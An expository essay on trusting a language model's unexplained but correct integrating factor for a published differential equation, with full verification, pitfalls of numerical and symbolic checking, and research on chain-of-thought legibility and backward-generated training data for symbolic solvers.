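# Should a model's correct but unexplained answer be accepted? The case of an integrating factor

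## The case: a working integrating factor with no derivation

A language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to text, sometimes answers a mathematical problem correctly although nobody can say how it arrived at the answer. Whether to accept such an answer is partly a question about mathematics and partly one about knowledge and trust. An integrating factor is a convenient example. It is a one-line formula that turns a difficult differential equation into one that ordinary calculus can handle, and a reader who remembers some first-year calculus can follow the essentials.

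### Differential equations and exactness

The unknown in a differential equation is a function, rather than a number as in school algebra, and the equation relates that function to its rate of change. The first example in the online text *Introduction to Ordinary Differential Equations*, rewritten here in x and y, is dy/dx = 2x. A solution is a function y whose slope at each point x is 2x. The function y = x² is a solution, and so is y = x² + C for any constant C. A differential equation usually has a family of solutions like this, and one further fact, such as the value of y at x = 0, picks out a single member.

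That equation is easy because only x appears on the right, so one integration finishes the job. Trouble starts when y appears there too, since nobody can directly integrate an expression containing the very function they are looking for. One way round begins by writing the equation as

P(x, y) dx + Q(x, y) dy = 0.

Suppose some function H(x, y) has P as its derivative in x (holding y fixed) and Q as its derivative in y (holding x fixed). Then the left side is the total change in H, and the equation sets that change to zero. The solutions are therefore the curves H = c, for constant c. Mathematicians call such an equation exact. For example, y dx + x dy = 0 is exact, with H = xy, and its solutions are the curves xy = c.

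Levermore (2022), in *Exact Differential Forms and Integrating Factors*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, credits Leonhard Euler with a test for exactness that does not require finding H first. Differentiating H in x and then in y gives the same result as the reverse order, so in an exact equation the y-derivative of P must equal the x-derivative of Q. Conversely, Euler showed that if the two derivatives agree throughout a region of the plane with no holes, the equation is exact there. For y dx + x dy, both derivatives are 1.

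Changing a sign gives y dx − x dy = 0, which is not exact because the two derivatives are 1 and −1. Multiplying it by 1/y² gives (1/y) dx − (x/y²) dy = 0, which is exact because both derivatives are −1/y². Here H is x/y, and the solutions are straight lines through the origin. The multiplier 1/y² is an integrating factor, a function that makes a differential equation exact when multiplied into it, so that the equation can be solved by integration. Multiplying an equation by something nonzero does not change its solutions, but solutions can appear or disappear where the factor is zero or undefined, as Ximera's textbook chapter *Integrating Factors* warns. For instance, y = 0 solves y dx − x dy = 0, but dividing by y² loses that solution.

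According to *Integrating Factors*, a page of Brown University course notes, Alexis Clairaut was the first to discover such factors, and Euler turned them into a method by setting out classes of equations that have one.

### A factor whose derivation everybody knows

Most students meet integrating factors in the linear first-order equation, y' + p(x)y = q(x), where y' is short for dy/dx. The derivation takes a few lines, and Math Insight's *Solving linear ordinary differential equations using an integrating factor* builds it from the product rule. Multiply the equation by an unknown function μ(x), so that the left side becomes μy' + μpy. The product rule gives (μy)' = μy' + μ'y. These two expressions match if μ' = pμ, that is, if μ grows at a rate p times its own size, and the function that does so is

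μ = e^(∫p dx).

The left side is now the derivative of a single product, and one integration finds it.

Math Insight solves the equation y' + y = x², using different variable names. Here p = 1, so the integrating factor is e^x, and multiplying by it turns the equation into (e^x y)' = x²e^x. Integrating by parts twice gives e^x y = (x² − 2x + 2)e^x + C, and dividing by e^x gives y = x² − 2x + 2 + Ce^(−x). Differentiating this solution gives y' = 2x − 2 − Ce^(−x), and adding y gives x², which confirms it.

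Someone who has followed this can explain every part of the factor. It is an exponential because its derivative has to be proportional to the factor itself. The exponent is the integral of p because p is the ratio of the derivative to the factor at each point. The constant of integration can be omitted because any integrating factor will work.

### An equation outside the usual recipes

For a general equation P dx + Q dy = 0, the factor μ has to make the y-derivative of μP equal the x-derivative of μQ. Written out, with subscripts for derivatives, that is

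P μ_y − Q μ_x + (P_y − Q_x) μ = 0.

This is a differential equation for μ, and it is hard to solve because μ depends on two variables. Levermore points out that finding its general solution is equivalent to finding the general solution of the original equation. But a single nonzero solution is enough, so textbooks guess a simple form for μ, usually a function of x alone or of y alone, and check whether the condition can hold.

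The running example is an equation on which those guesses fail:

(x + 1)y dx − (x² + x − xy − y²) dy = 0.

The equation comes from Duarte, Duarte and da Mota (2001), *A Method to Tackle First Order Ordinary Differential Equations with Liouvillian Functions*. The three physicists, at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, designed it to be fairly simple but unsolvable by any other method they knew. *Determining Liouvillian First Integrals for Dynamical Systems in the Plane* (Avellar, Duarte and colleagues, 2006), which describes a package for the computer-algebra system Maple, reports that Maple's own differential equation solver, dsolve, did not solve the equation. That test used Maple 10, which is twenty years old.

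The usual methods fail here. The y-derivative of P is x + 1 and the x-derivative of Q is −2x − 1 + y, so the equation is not exact. Their difference is 3x + 2 − y. A factor in x alone exists only if this difference divided by Q is free of y, but the quotient is −(3x + 2 − y)/(x² + x − xy − y²), and y does not cancel. There is no factor in y alone either, because −(3x + 2 − y)/((x + 1)y) depends on x.

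Ximera has a more generous recipe, which allows any function of x times any function of y. It needs functions a(x) and b(y) with

3x + 2 − y = −a(x)(x² + x − xy − y²) − b(y)(x + 1)y.

Setting x = −1 removes the last term and leaves 1 + y = a(−1)(y − y²). No single number a(−1) satisfies this for every y, so no factor of this wider kind exists either. The argument also applies to regions that exclude x = −1, because fixing y shows that a would have to be a ratio of polynomials.

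Suppose, then, that somebody gives the equation to a language model and asks for an integrating factor, and the model returns

μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)²

with no explanation. The case is an illustration, built on a published equation and its published factor, and not the record of an actual exchange. The factor does pass the test for exactness.

Little in the equation suggests this integrating factor. In the linear case, the exponent is the integral of a coefficient visible in the equation. Here, nothing in the equation is divided by y, and x + y does not appear. It is also unclear why the exponent is x/y rather than y/x, or why x + y is squared. The formulas e^(y/x)/(x + y)² and e^(x/y)/(x + y) look just as plausible, but both are wrong.

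The reply lacks two things that are easily confused: a derivation, which is a chain of steps from the problem to the answer, and a process account, which is a true description of how the model got there. Duarte and colleagues found the same factor by a systematic search, so a derivation can be reconstructed, but their search isn't evidence of how the model found it. The model may have reproduced the formula from its training text, which could easily have included a paper available for decades. It may instead have tried different forms until one worked, or used a method that no textbook names, and the formula would look the same in every case.

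### How a language model produces an answer

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so a formula such as e^(x/y)/(x + y)² is produced one token at a time. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and the arithmetic that combines those numbers does not divide into steps of calculus that somebody could copy out. Many current models write out some working, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. They generate the working by the same procedure, and each later token can depend on it.

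The user often can't read the derivation in the model's working. Sometimes there is no working. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, describes a setting that turns reasoning off on some models, and Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, notes that a model may skip the working when a request is simple. More often the working exists but the company withholds it. OpenAI provides a summary on request but not the original text. In a sample response in its guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model produced are reasoning that the user never sees. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return the working blank by default. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original. A derivation displayed above the integrating factor may therefore be a different model's summary of the original working.

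Even the complete text can mislead a reader about which steps matter. Du and colleagues ran small open models from the Qwen3 family on competition and school mathematics problems. They cut each piece of working into steps, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. By their measure, a step matters if including it changes that proportion. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second, which was similar, uncovered a sign error the model had already made in placing a point, and raised the proportion from about 52% to about 94%.

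The researchers then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text alone. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for the task came near that limit when the final answer was wrong. When the answer was right, as it is for someone with a working integrating factor, the model found only a small part of what there was to find.

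Switching on the longer "thinking" mode in the smallest model increased the share of responses in which the model was, from the first step on, more likely than not to end at the correct answer. That share rose from 24% to 61%, so much of the improvement came from problems that were effectively solved before the written steps began. These models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have, and most of the measurements were made with thinking mode off, so it is uncertain how far the figures carry over to a frontier model. They are still a good reason not to treat a readable derivation as a process account without further evidence.

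### What the case leaves open

For the linear equation, a few lines of algebra show that the integrating factor is correct and give a student grounds for using it. A student who follows them also comes to know the result and see why it holds. When the algebra is missing, some of these can be true without the others.

The function μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² is a correct answer if it makes the equation exact. Whether it does is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone asking a model or running a test.

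Whether someone may rely on the integrating factor is a question about what they should do, and the answer can differ from person to person. A student sketching a few solution curves risks very little. An engineer who builds the formula into control software risks much more, and a mathematician who rests a theorem on it puts everyone who later uses the theorem at risk. Relying on a result here means adopting it as a basis for action or further work, which people often do with results they only half believe. Whether the result turns out to be true does not settle whether it was reasonable to rely on it.

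Someone who pastes in the model's formula untested has a correct answer, but most philosophers would not count a lucky correct answer as knowledge. Someone who trusts the same formula after reading it in Duarte and colleagues seems better placed, even without working through the mathematics. The difference lies in the source and the reader's reasons for trusting it. If a model is usually right about such things but gives no reasons, it is not obvious which of these two cases trusting it resembles.

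A reader could check the factor line by line, be certain that it works, and still not understand why the exponent is x/y. The difference would show if we replaced (x + 1)y in the equation with (x + 2)y and asked what happens to the factor. A reader who understands why the original factor works would have somewhere to start, while one who has only the formula can do little except ask the model about the new equation.

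## Checking that the factor works

Half a page of calculus is enough to determine whether μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² is an integrating factor for the running example, though finding a factor in the first place is much harder. The calculation needs only the equation and the formula, so it would be the same if the formula had come from a textbook or a lucky guess.

In the running example, P = (x + 1)y and Q = −(x² + x − xy − y²). The factor works if the y-derivative of μP equals the x-derivative of μQ at every point where μ exists, not just at one or two. μ is undefined where y = 0, because its exponent divides by y, and where x + y = 0, because its denominator is zero.

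A check tests an answer against stated conditions without using the way somebody found it. A complete check, if done correctly, catches every wrong answer, while a partial check catches only some. Both kinds are available here, and they are easy to confuse because substituting numbers and seeing the decimals agree can feel more convincing than algebra.

### The calculation

The derivatives of μ come first. Differentiating e^(x/y) in x multiplies it by 1/y, and differentiating it in y multiplies it by −x/y². Differentiating 1/(x + y)² in either variable multiplies it by −2/(x + y). So

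μ_x = μ(1/y − 2/(x + y)) = μ(x − y)/(y(x + y)),

μ_y = −μ(x/y² + 2/(x + y)).

By the product rule, the y-derivative of μP is μP_y + μ_yP. Since P_y = x + 1, this is

(μP)_y = μ(x + 1)(1 − x/y − 2y/(x + y)).

Over the common denominator y(x + y), the last bracket has the numerator y(x + y) − x(x + y) − 2y², which is −(x² + y²). The left side is therefore

(μP)_y = −μ(x + 1)(x² + y²)/(y(x + y)).

The right side takes more work. Here Q_x = y − 2x − 1, and the product rule gives

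(μQ)_x = μ[y − 2x − 1 − (x² + x − xy − y²)(x − y)/(y(x + y))].

Over the same denominator, the numerator is (y − 2x − 1)(xy + y²) minus (x² + x − xy − y²)(x − y). The first product expands to y³ − xy² − 2x²y − xy − y², and the second to x³ + x² − 2x²y − xy + y³. Subtracting leaves −x³ − x² − xy² − y², which factors as −(x + 1)(x² + y²). So

(μQ)_x = −μ(x + 1)(x² + y²)/(y(x + y)),

which is the same expression as before. This is a complete check of the exactness condition, because every step is an equality that holds wherever y and x + y are nonzero.

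Checking a single point can still catch algebra mistakes. At (2, 1), P = 3, Q = −3, P_y = 3 and Q_x = −4. The factor is μ = e²/9, with μ_x = μ/3 and μ_y = −8μ/3. The left side, 3μ − 8μ, and the right side, −4μ − μ, both equal −5μ = −5e²/9, or about −4.105. The general formula gives the same value.

### Testing at points

The arithmetic at (2, 1) takes a minute, but it doesn't replace the algebra. One of the wrong formulas that look just as plausible, ν = e^(x/y)/(x + y), shows why the algebra is needed. Its denominator is missing the square.

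| Point (x, y) | y-derivative of νP | x-derivative of νQ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.183 | −0.183 | passes |
| (2, 3) | −0.312 | −0.312 | passes |
| (3, 4) | −0.389 | −0.389 | passes |
| (2, 1) | −9.852 | −14.778 | fails |

Somebody who tried the first three points, which are natural ones to try, would conclude that ν works. The matches are exact, with no help from rounding. The same algebra as before shows that the two sides differ by

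(νP)_y − (νQ)_x = (x − y + 1)e^(x/y)/(x + y),

and this is zero all along the line y = x + 1. The first three points lie on that line. At (2, 1), the difference is 2e²/3, about 4.926.

Choosing points at random makes such an accident unlikely. If x and y are independent random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, 999 of the million pairs lie on the bad line, so ν passes a single test about once in a thousand tries and two independent tests about once in a million.

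*Testing polynomial equality* (2017) gives a general method for checking whether two polynomials are equal. The test compares them at 100 random points, with each variable's value chosen at random from a set of more than 2d numbers, where d is the highest degree of any term in the two polynomials. If the polynomials differ, the probability that they agree at one random point is at most d divided by the size of the set (the Schwartz–Zippel lemma), which is less than a half. The chance that two different polynomials agree all 100 times is therefore below one in 10^30.

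The recipe applies to the running example because the exponential cancels. Every term of (μP)_y − (μQ)_x contains μ, so dividing by μ and multiplying by y(x + y) leaves a polynomial of degree at most 3. A nonzero polynomial in x and y of degree at most 3 cannot vanish at all sixteen points where x and y are each 1, 2, 3 or 4, so exact evaluations at those points would prove whether the factor works. The wrong factor ν would pass at the three points in the table and fail at the other thirteen.

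Without a bound like that, passing at many points makes an identity likely but does not prove it, while one point at which the two sides really differ is enough to reject the formula. Maple's testeq command works this way. In *Improving "testeq"*, Monagan describes how it replaces the variables with random numbers and computes modulo a prime, keeping only remainders after division by that prime, which avoids rounding. The command correctly accepts e^(2x)x(x − 1) − (e^x)²(x² − x) as zero, but Monagan was still proposing ways to make it handle square roots and trigonometric functions properly.

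The small probabilities also apply only when the points are drawn at random after the formula is fixed. If a reply gave the wrong factor ν with a worked test at (1, 2), all the arithmetic in the test would be right, but a reader who repeated it would learn nothing new.

### From the factor to the solutions

The next job is to integrate the exact equation, which means finding the function H with x-derivative μP and y-derivative μQ.

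Start with μP and hold y fixed. The substitution u = 1 + x/y gives x + y = yu, dx = y du and e^(x/y) = e^(u − 1), and the integral becomes

∫ μP dx = e^(−1) ∫ [y e^u/u + (1 − y) e^u/u²] du.

The function e^u/u has no antiderivative that can be written with elementary functions such as powers, exponentials and logarithms, so mathematicians have named one of its antiderivatives the exponential integral, Ei. For negative t, Ei(t) is the integral of e^s/s from −∞ to t. For positive t, this integral crosses s = 0, near which e^s/s is unbounded, so the definition leaves out the interval from −ε to ε and takes the limit as ε shrinks to 0. The check uses only the fact that the derivative of Ei(t) is e^t/t.

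Integrating by parts, ∫ e^u/u² du = Ei(u) − e^u/u. The two copies of Ei(u) have weights y and 1 − y, which add up to 1. Putting x and y back gives

H = e^(−1)Ei(1 + x/y) − y(1 − y)e^(x/y)/(x + y),

plus, possibly, some function of y alone, because the integration held y fixed.

Differentiation settles that last question and verifies the rest. The derivative of the Ei term with respect to x is e^(x/y)/(x + y), and the second term subtracts x(1 − y)e^(x/y)/(x + y)². The total is e^(x/y)(x + y − x + xy)/(x + y)², which equals μ(x + 1)y, or μP.

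In y, the derivative is e^(x/y) multiplied by

−x/(y(x + y)) + x(1 − y)/(y(x + y)) − (1 − 2y)/(x + y) + y(1 − y)/(x + y)².

The first two terms combine to −x/(x + y). Over the denominator (x + y)², the numerator of the whole expression is (2y − x − 1)(x + y) + y − y², which expands to −(x² + x − xy − y²). So H_y = μQ, no extra function of y is needed, and the solutions are

e^(−1)Ei(1 + x/y) − y(1 − y)e^(x/y)/(x + y) = C.

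A starting value fixes C. For the solution through (2, 1), the second term is zero because y = 1, so C = Ei(3)/e, or about 3.654. The slope at that point is −P/Q = 1.

This second verification is also complete, but it checks a different claim. A reader who wants only the solutions can skip the factor, differentiate H, and see that the ratio of its two derivatives is P/Q, while a reader who wants only the factor can stop before Ei appears.

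### Two solutions that the formula misses

No value of C fits the starting value y = 0 at x = 1, because the formula for H divides by y. Yet the original equation has a solution through that point, the line y = 0. Along that line, P = 0 and dy = 0, so both terms of the equation vanish.

The line y = −x is also a solution. On it, P and Q both equal −(x² + x) and dy = −dx, so P dx + Q dy = 0. The starting value y = −1 at x = 1 leads to this line, and the formula is again undefined on it.

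The factor μ is still correct, since it makes the equation exact wherever μ is defined. But this doesn't mean that the curves H = C are all the solutions. Duarte et al. and Avellar et al. both give the formula as the solution without listing the two lines y = 0 and x + y = 0, even though their search for the factor begins with the polynomials y and x + y.

Multiplying by a factor can also add solutions where the factor is zero. University of Florida's *2.5 Notes* includes an equation that gains the solution y = 0 when multiplied by xy², and recommends checking whether solutions of μ = 0 also solve the original equation. That check finds nothing in the running example, because μ is an exponential and is never zero. The candidates there are the lines where μ is undefined, and each has to be substituted into the original equation.

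The two lines also cut the plane into four wedges. None of the wedges has a hole, so by the theorem of Euler's that Levermore describes, equality of the two derivatives guarantees exactness inside each one. A curve H = C can have pieces in several wedges, and the solution through a given point is only the piece containing that point. The lines can meet other solution curves only where P and Q are both zero, at (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Everywhere else the equation fixes a single direction, and a solution that starts on one of the lines stays on it. Adding y = 0 and y = −x completes the list of solution curves.

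### Slips in copying, notation and software

A complete check can still go wrong if the user miscopies the equation. Suppose the user leaves out the single x in Q when typing the equation into the check, so that Q reads x² − xy − y². The correct factor then fails, and at (2, 1) the two sides differ by 5e²/27, about 1.37. This is annoying but harmless, because the failure sends the user back to look for the cause. It is worse if the user drops the x earlier, when copying the equation from an engineering problem, and then gives the same wrong equation to both the model and the check. A factor that works for the wrong equation will pass, and the user can catch the mistake only by comparing the equation with the original problem.

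Differing sign conventions can also make a correct factor appear to fail the check. Avellar and colleagues write the equation as dy/dx = M/N and require the x-derivative of RN plus the y-derivative of RM to be zero, where R is the factor. Their N is −Q. A reader who uses their condition but substitutes Q for N will get −10e²/9 (about −8.21) at (2, 1) instead of zero.

Their solution has a similar pitfall. It contains Ei(1, −(x + y)/y), which in Maple means the integral of e^(−s)/s from the second argument to infinity, not the ordinary Ei. Converting it to the ordinary Ei changes the sign and can add an imaginary constant, which C absorbs. Anyone who reads it as the one-argument Ei of −(x + y)/y and differentiates it will wrongly conclude that the solution fails.

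Most people would give the algebra to a program or another model, but programs make mistakes too. Maxima, a free computer-algebra system, has a function called zeroequiv that tests whether an expression in one variable is zero. In *Re: zeroequiv*, a message to a Maxima mailing list, Smith replies to a user for whom the function returned TRUE on x|x| − x². That expression is zero when x is positive, but it is −2 at x = −1. The user's trace showed that the program generated only one random number, whereas Smith had expected it to test several points. A later message to the list, *numerical testing of identity* (2012), reports that zeroequiv also wrongly identified sin(x + 1/1000) − sin(x) as zero, and even sin(1/1000), which is about 0.001. These reports are old and may no longer describe Maxima, but they are still a reason to run a second program when much depends on the answer, preferably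 one that uses a different method.

Smith also wondered whether a "slightly sloppy" test might be useful, one that would treat (x − 2)/(x − 2) as equal to 1 even though the fraction is undefined at x = 2. People often simplify this way, but it makes it easy to lose track of a line like y = 0, because cancelling removes the denominator that shows where the expression is undefined.

More decimal places do not solve every numerical problem. *Calcium* (2020), a paper on exact computation with real and complex numbers, gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never equal to 1. At N = 4 it is less than 1 by about 2 × 10^(−24), but ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits, returns exactly 1.

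### Why no program can check every formula

A symbolic check ends with somebody recognising that an expression is zero. In the running example that took one subtraction. But Daniel Richardson proved in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968) that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it is zero everywhere. The class contains expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2 by arithmetic, composition, and the exponential, sine and absolute value functions.

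Bjorn Poonen's survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) covers a later version of the result that uses a smaller class. The argument goes back to Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No such method exists. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas containing sines can encode the same question, so no algorithm can always decide whether a function f built in this way is ever negative. The functions |f| and f are the same exactly when f is never negative, so an algorithm that could always decide whether |f| − f is zero could also decide whether f is ever negative, which is impossible. Poonen gives the example of a program that marks homework and has to decide whether a student's formula and the official one define the same function.

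The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for the whole class. It does not make any particular identity unprovable, and a program can always stop and report that it couldn't decide. Restricting the class can also remove the obstacle. Chen, Fang and van der Hoeven (2026), in *A zero-test for D-algebraic transseries*, begin by asking how a program could establish that e^(x+y) − e^x e^y is zero. The program needs to be told that the exponential is its own derivative and that its value at 0 is 1, since 5e^x also has the first property. Algorithms already exist for power series that satisfy polynomial differential equations, given enough starting values to determine them. Chen and colleagues extend these algorithms to transseries, a larger class of infinite expansions that can also contain exponentials and logarithms.

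The running example doesn't need these methods. Differentiating μ gives μ times a ratio of polynomials, so the exponential cancels and the exactness condition reduces to comparing polynomials with whole-number coefficients, which are equal exactly when their coefficients match. The cancellation uses only the fact that the exponential is its own derivative. Verifying the solution also requires the identity e^(−1) · e^(1 + x/y) = e^(x/y), which Chen and colleagues start from.

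This way around the problem is fairly general. Duarte and colleagues build their method on integrating factors that are the exponential of a ratio of polynomials, multiplied by powers of polynomials. μ has this form, and every factor of this kind cancels in the same way. Any remaining difficulty would come from the constants. Poonen points out that it is unclear whether there is a way to decide if e^(e^r) + e^s + t is zero for all rational numbers r, s and t. For constants built from exponentials and logarithms, *Calcium* describes another procedure of Richardson's, which always succeeds if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true but would run forever on a counterexample. The coefficients in the running example are whole numbers, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

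### After the check

A reader who has followed the algebra knows, without relying on the model, that μ is an integrating factor for this equation in all four wedges. Anyone who doubts that reader can repeat the algebra. With the two lines added, the reader also has every solution.

The result does not extend to nearby equations. With (x + 2)y in place of (x + 1)y, the same factor fails, and the two sides again differ by 5e²/27 at (2, 1). The calculation also used no information about the model, so it cannot show whether the model's next formula will pass.

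## Why some answers are easy to check and hard to find

Checking the factor took half a page of calculus, while Duarte and colleagues needed a systematic computer search to find it. The difference comes from the equation that every integrating factor must satisfy.

### The equation for μ

Applying the product rule to both sides of the exactness condition, (μP)_y = (μQ)_x, gives the equation quoted earlier:

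P μ_y − Q μ_x + (P_y − Q_x) μ = 0.

The equation for the integrating factor μ is a partial differential equation, meaning that it contains derivatives of μ with respect to more than one variable. To check a candidate, we compute both derivatives and see whether the sum is zero. Differentiation has a rule for every operation in a formula, so the check always finishes. There is no such set of rules for finding μ.

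The standard way to solve an equation of this type is to follow the unknown function along certain curves. Here they turn out to be the solution curves of the original equation, on which dy/dx = −P/Q. As x increases along one of them, μ changes at the rate μ_x − (P/Q)μ_y, and the partial differential equation says what that rate is:

dμ/dx = μ(P_y − Q_x)/Q.

In the running example this gives −7μ/3 at (2, 1). The solution curve has slope 1 there, so the rate should be μ_x + μ_y, and the values found earlier, μ/3 and −8μ/3, do add up to −7μ/3. If we knew the whole curve, we could integrate this rate to get μ, but we wanted μ in order to find the curves. Cheb-Terrab and Roche (1997) call the equation for μ "as difficult as the original problem" in *Integrating Factors and ODE Patterns*, which describes an equation solver for Maple.

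One solution is enough, so guessing is allowed, but there are many expressions to guess from. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) generated practice problems from x, the whole numbers from −5 to 5 except 0, the four operations of arithmetic, and 15 functions such as exp, log and sine. If y is added to that vocabulary, writing μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² takes six operations, and about 52 trillion expressions have exactly six. Many of them are undefined or equal to one another, but there are still too many to go through by hand.

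### Starting from the answer

It is easy to construct an equation from a chosen integrating factor. Choose any μ and any function H, and set P = H_x/μ and Q = H_y/μ. Multiplying P dx + Q dy by μ gives the total differential of H, so μ is an integrating factor. Cheb-Terrab and Roche call this inverse problem trivial, and their program uses it to recognise equations that fit a known pattern.

For example, keep μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² and choose H = y²e^(x/y)/(x + y). Two differentiations give P = xy and Q = −(x² − xy − y²), so μ is a factor for

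xy dx − (x² − xy − y²) dy = 0.

The same μ is also an integrating factor for y dx − x dy = 0. Multiplying the left side by μ gives e^s/(1 + s)² ds, where s = x/y, and this is exact because it involves only s. If μ works for two equations, it works for their sum, and the sum of these two is the running example, (x + 1)y dx − (x² + x − xy − y²) dy = 0. Someone who started with μ could have constructed this example in a few minutes without any method for finding integrating factors.

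Lample and Charton, who were then at Facebook, used the same trick to train a neural network. A network needs millions of solved examples, and a program that solves equations can supply only those it can already solve. They therefore generated random solutions and worked back to the equations. One of their solutions is y = x log(c/x). Solving for the constant gives c = xe^(y/x), and differentiating in x gives

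e^(y/x)(1 + y' − y/x) = 0.

Simplifying gives xy' − y + x = 0, a practice problem with a known answer. The factor cancelled in this step, e^(y/x)/x, is an integrating factor of the equation.

They produced 40 million first-order equations this way. In testing, the network wrote up to 50 candidate solutions for each equation, and a computer-algebra program checked each one by substituting it into the equation. On 500 first-order equations, the network's top candidate was right 81.2% of the time, and at least one of the 50 was right 97.0% of the time. Mathematica, a commercial computer-algebra system, solved 77.2% with a limit of 30 seconds per equation.

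Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that the comparison favoured the network. *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019) concentrates on integrals, where the test against Mathematica used only problems built backwards. Differentiating a random function usually makes it longer, so these problems were long expressions with much shorter integrals. People rarely need to integrate such expressions. The network had also learned from problems with the same bias. When Lample and Charton trained it only on integrals built backwards and tested it on problems that a computer-algebra system had solved forwards, it succeeded on 27.5%, even with 50 candidates.

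Davis also pointed out that the network always gives an answer. A backward-built problem that is changed slightly will almost certainly have no elementary integral, but the network will still give an answer. Mathematica would give up or run out of time, which is better if a wrong answer is worse than none. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports that a later analysis of the data found up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training example only by a constant or a sign. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the network handles unfamiliar problems, although every solution that passed the substitution test was still correct.

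### FISolver

*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies backward generation to a language model and a problem very close to this one. The model looks for a first integral, a function V that stays constant along every solution. H is a first integral of the running example, and V gives an integrating factor, μ = V_x/P.

Their equations give dx/dt and dy/dt separately, where t is time, and V may depend on x, y and t. To build a problem, a program can pick V and dx/dt at random. Since V must not change along a solution,

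V_t + V_x dx/dt + V_y dy/dt = 0,

and this determines dy/dt. If V = x² + y, for instance, dy/dt has to be −2x times dx/dt. In one of the paper's examples dx/dt is (xy + 2y)/(2tx² + 4tx + ty), and it is hard to see from the resulting pair of equations that anything as simple as x² + y stays constant.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 400,000 such pairs, using two ordinary graphics cards. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer. A formula that passed the check got full marks, and a wrong one got partial credit if it was a few symbols away from a known answer. In use, the model proposes a list of candidates, and a program differentiates each one to check whether it stays constant. The table shows the percentage of problems on which at least one candidate passed, for the version of the model tuned to hard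 problems.

| Test set | FISolver, 5 candidates | FISolver, 70 candidates | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41.8 | 74.7 | 74.0 |
| Hard | 33.5 | 63.7 | 23.3 |

On the hard set, going from 5 candidates to 70 nearly doubles the success rate. A user may have to discard 69 wrong formulas to get a correct one, which would be useless if a person had to judge each by eye. The method works because the check takes little computation and rejects every wrong formula, including near misses. On one system, the answer was log(x − y)/t, and an earlier version of the model found log(x − y) but combined it wrongly with t.

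FISolver's lead over Mathematica needs some qualification. Zhong and colleagues built the problems in both test sets by starting from the answers, so every problem was certain to have a short answer of the kind the model was trained on. The tasks also differed, because FISolver had to find one first integral, while Mathematica's DSolve command had to return the complete solution, which for two equations involving time requires two independent first integrals.

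A third test set, built in the forward direction, consisted of 1,000 equations that a specialised program called InSyDE had solved, often with answers containing dozens of operations. The general model did poorly on these. A version retrained for that family of equations solved 28.4%, and 35.4% when its training included 7,000 of InSyDE's solutions. InSyDE's two weaker search strategies solved 9.8% and 22.6%. Its strongest solved all of them because the researchers had used it to select the problems.

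FISolver would probably fail on the running example too. Its training answers contain only elementary functions and at most six operations, but H contains the exponential integral Ei. For this equation, the integrating factor is much easier to guess than the first integral.

### Certificates

Mathematicians and computer scientists call an object a certificate if it makes a claim easy to check, however hard the object was to find. The numbers 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime, because one multiplication confirms that their product is 8,051. An integrating factor certifies that an equation can be made exact. Engineers use Lyapunov functions, roughly energy-like quantities that never increase as a system runs, to certify that the system is stable. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that a model from Meta found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of a set of random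 problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms.

Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger introduced a well-known kind of certificate for sums in 1990. Xiong, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Formal Proofs of Combinatorial Identities via Wilf–Zeilberger Guidance and LLMs*, illustrate it with the identity

C(n,0)² + C(n,1)² + … + C(n,n)² = C(2n,n),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For n = 2 it says that 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The task is to prove it for every n at once.

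Dividing each term by the right side gives F(n,k) = C(n,k)²/C(2n,n), and the claim becomes that these fractions add up to 1. The certificate is the formula

R(n,k) = −k²(3n − 2k + 3)/(2(n − k + 1)²(2n + 1)).

Few people would guess this, but it is simple to use. Let G(n,k) = R(n,k)F(n,k) and check that

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

Dividing by F(n,k) leaves only ratios of polynomials. Clearing the denominators and writing m for n + 1 reduces the whole equation to

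(m − k)²(m + 2k) = m³ − 3mk² + 2k³,

which a reader can confirm by multiplying out. Now add the equation up over all k. On the right, each value of G cancels against the next, and only the two ends remain, where G is zero. The total for n + 1 is therefore the same as the total for n. For n = 0 the total is 1, so it is always 1.

The ends need some care. At k = n + 1, R has a zero in its denominator and F is zero too, so the product is undefined as written. Cancelling first gives

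G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)²(3n − 2k + 3)/(2(2n + 1)C(2n,n)).

G is zero at k = 0 and k = n + 2, but not at k = n + 1, where Xiong and colleagues state that it vanishes. For n = 1, G takes the values 0, −1/3, −1/6 and 0 at k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who stops at k = 2 gets a total of −1/6 and will think the proof has failed. The certificate is correct, and carrying the sum one step further fixes the proof.

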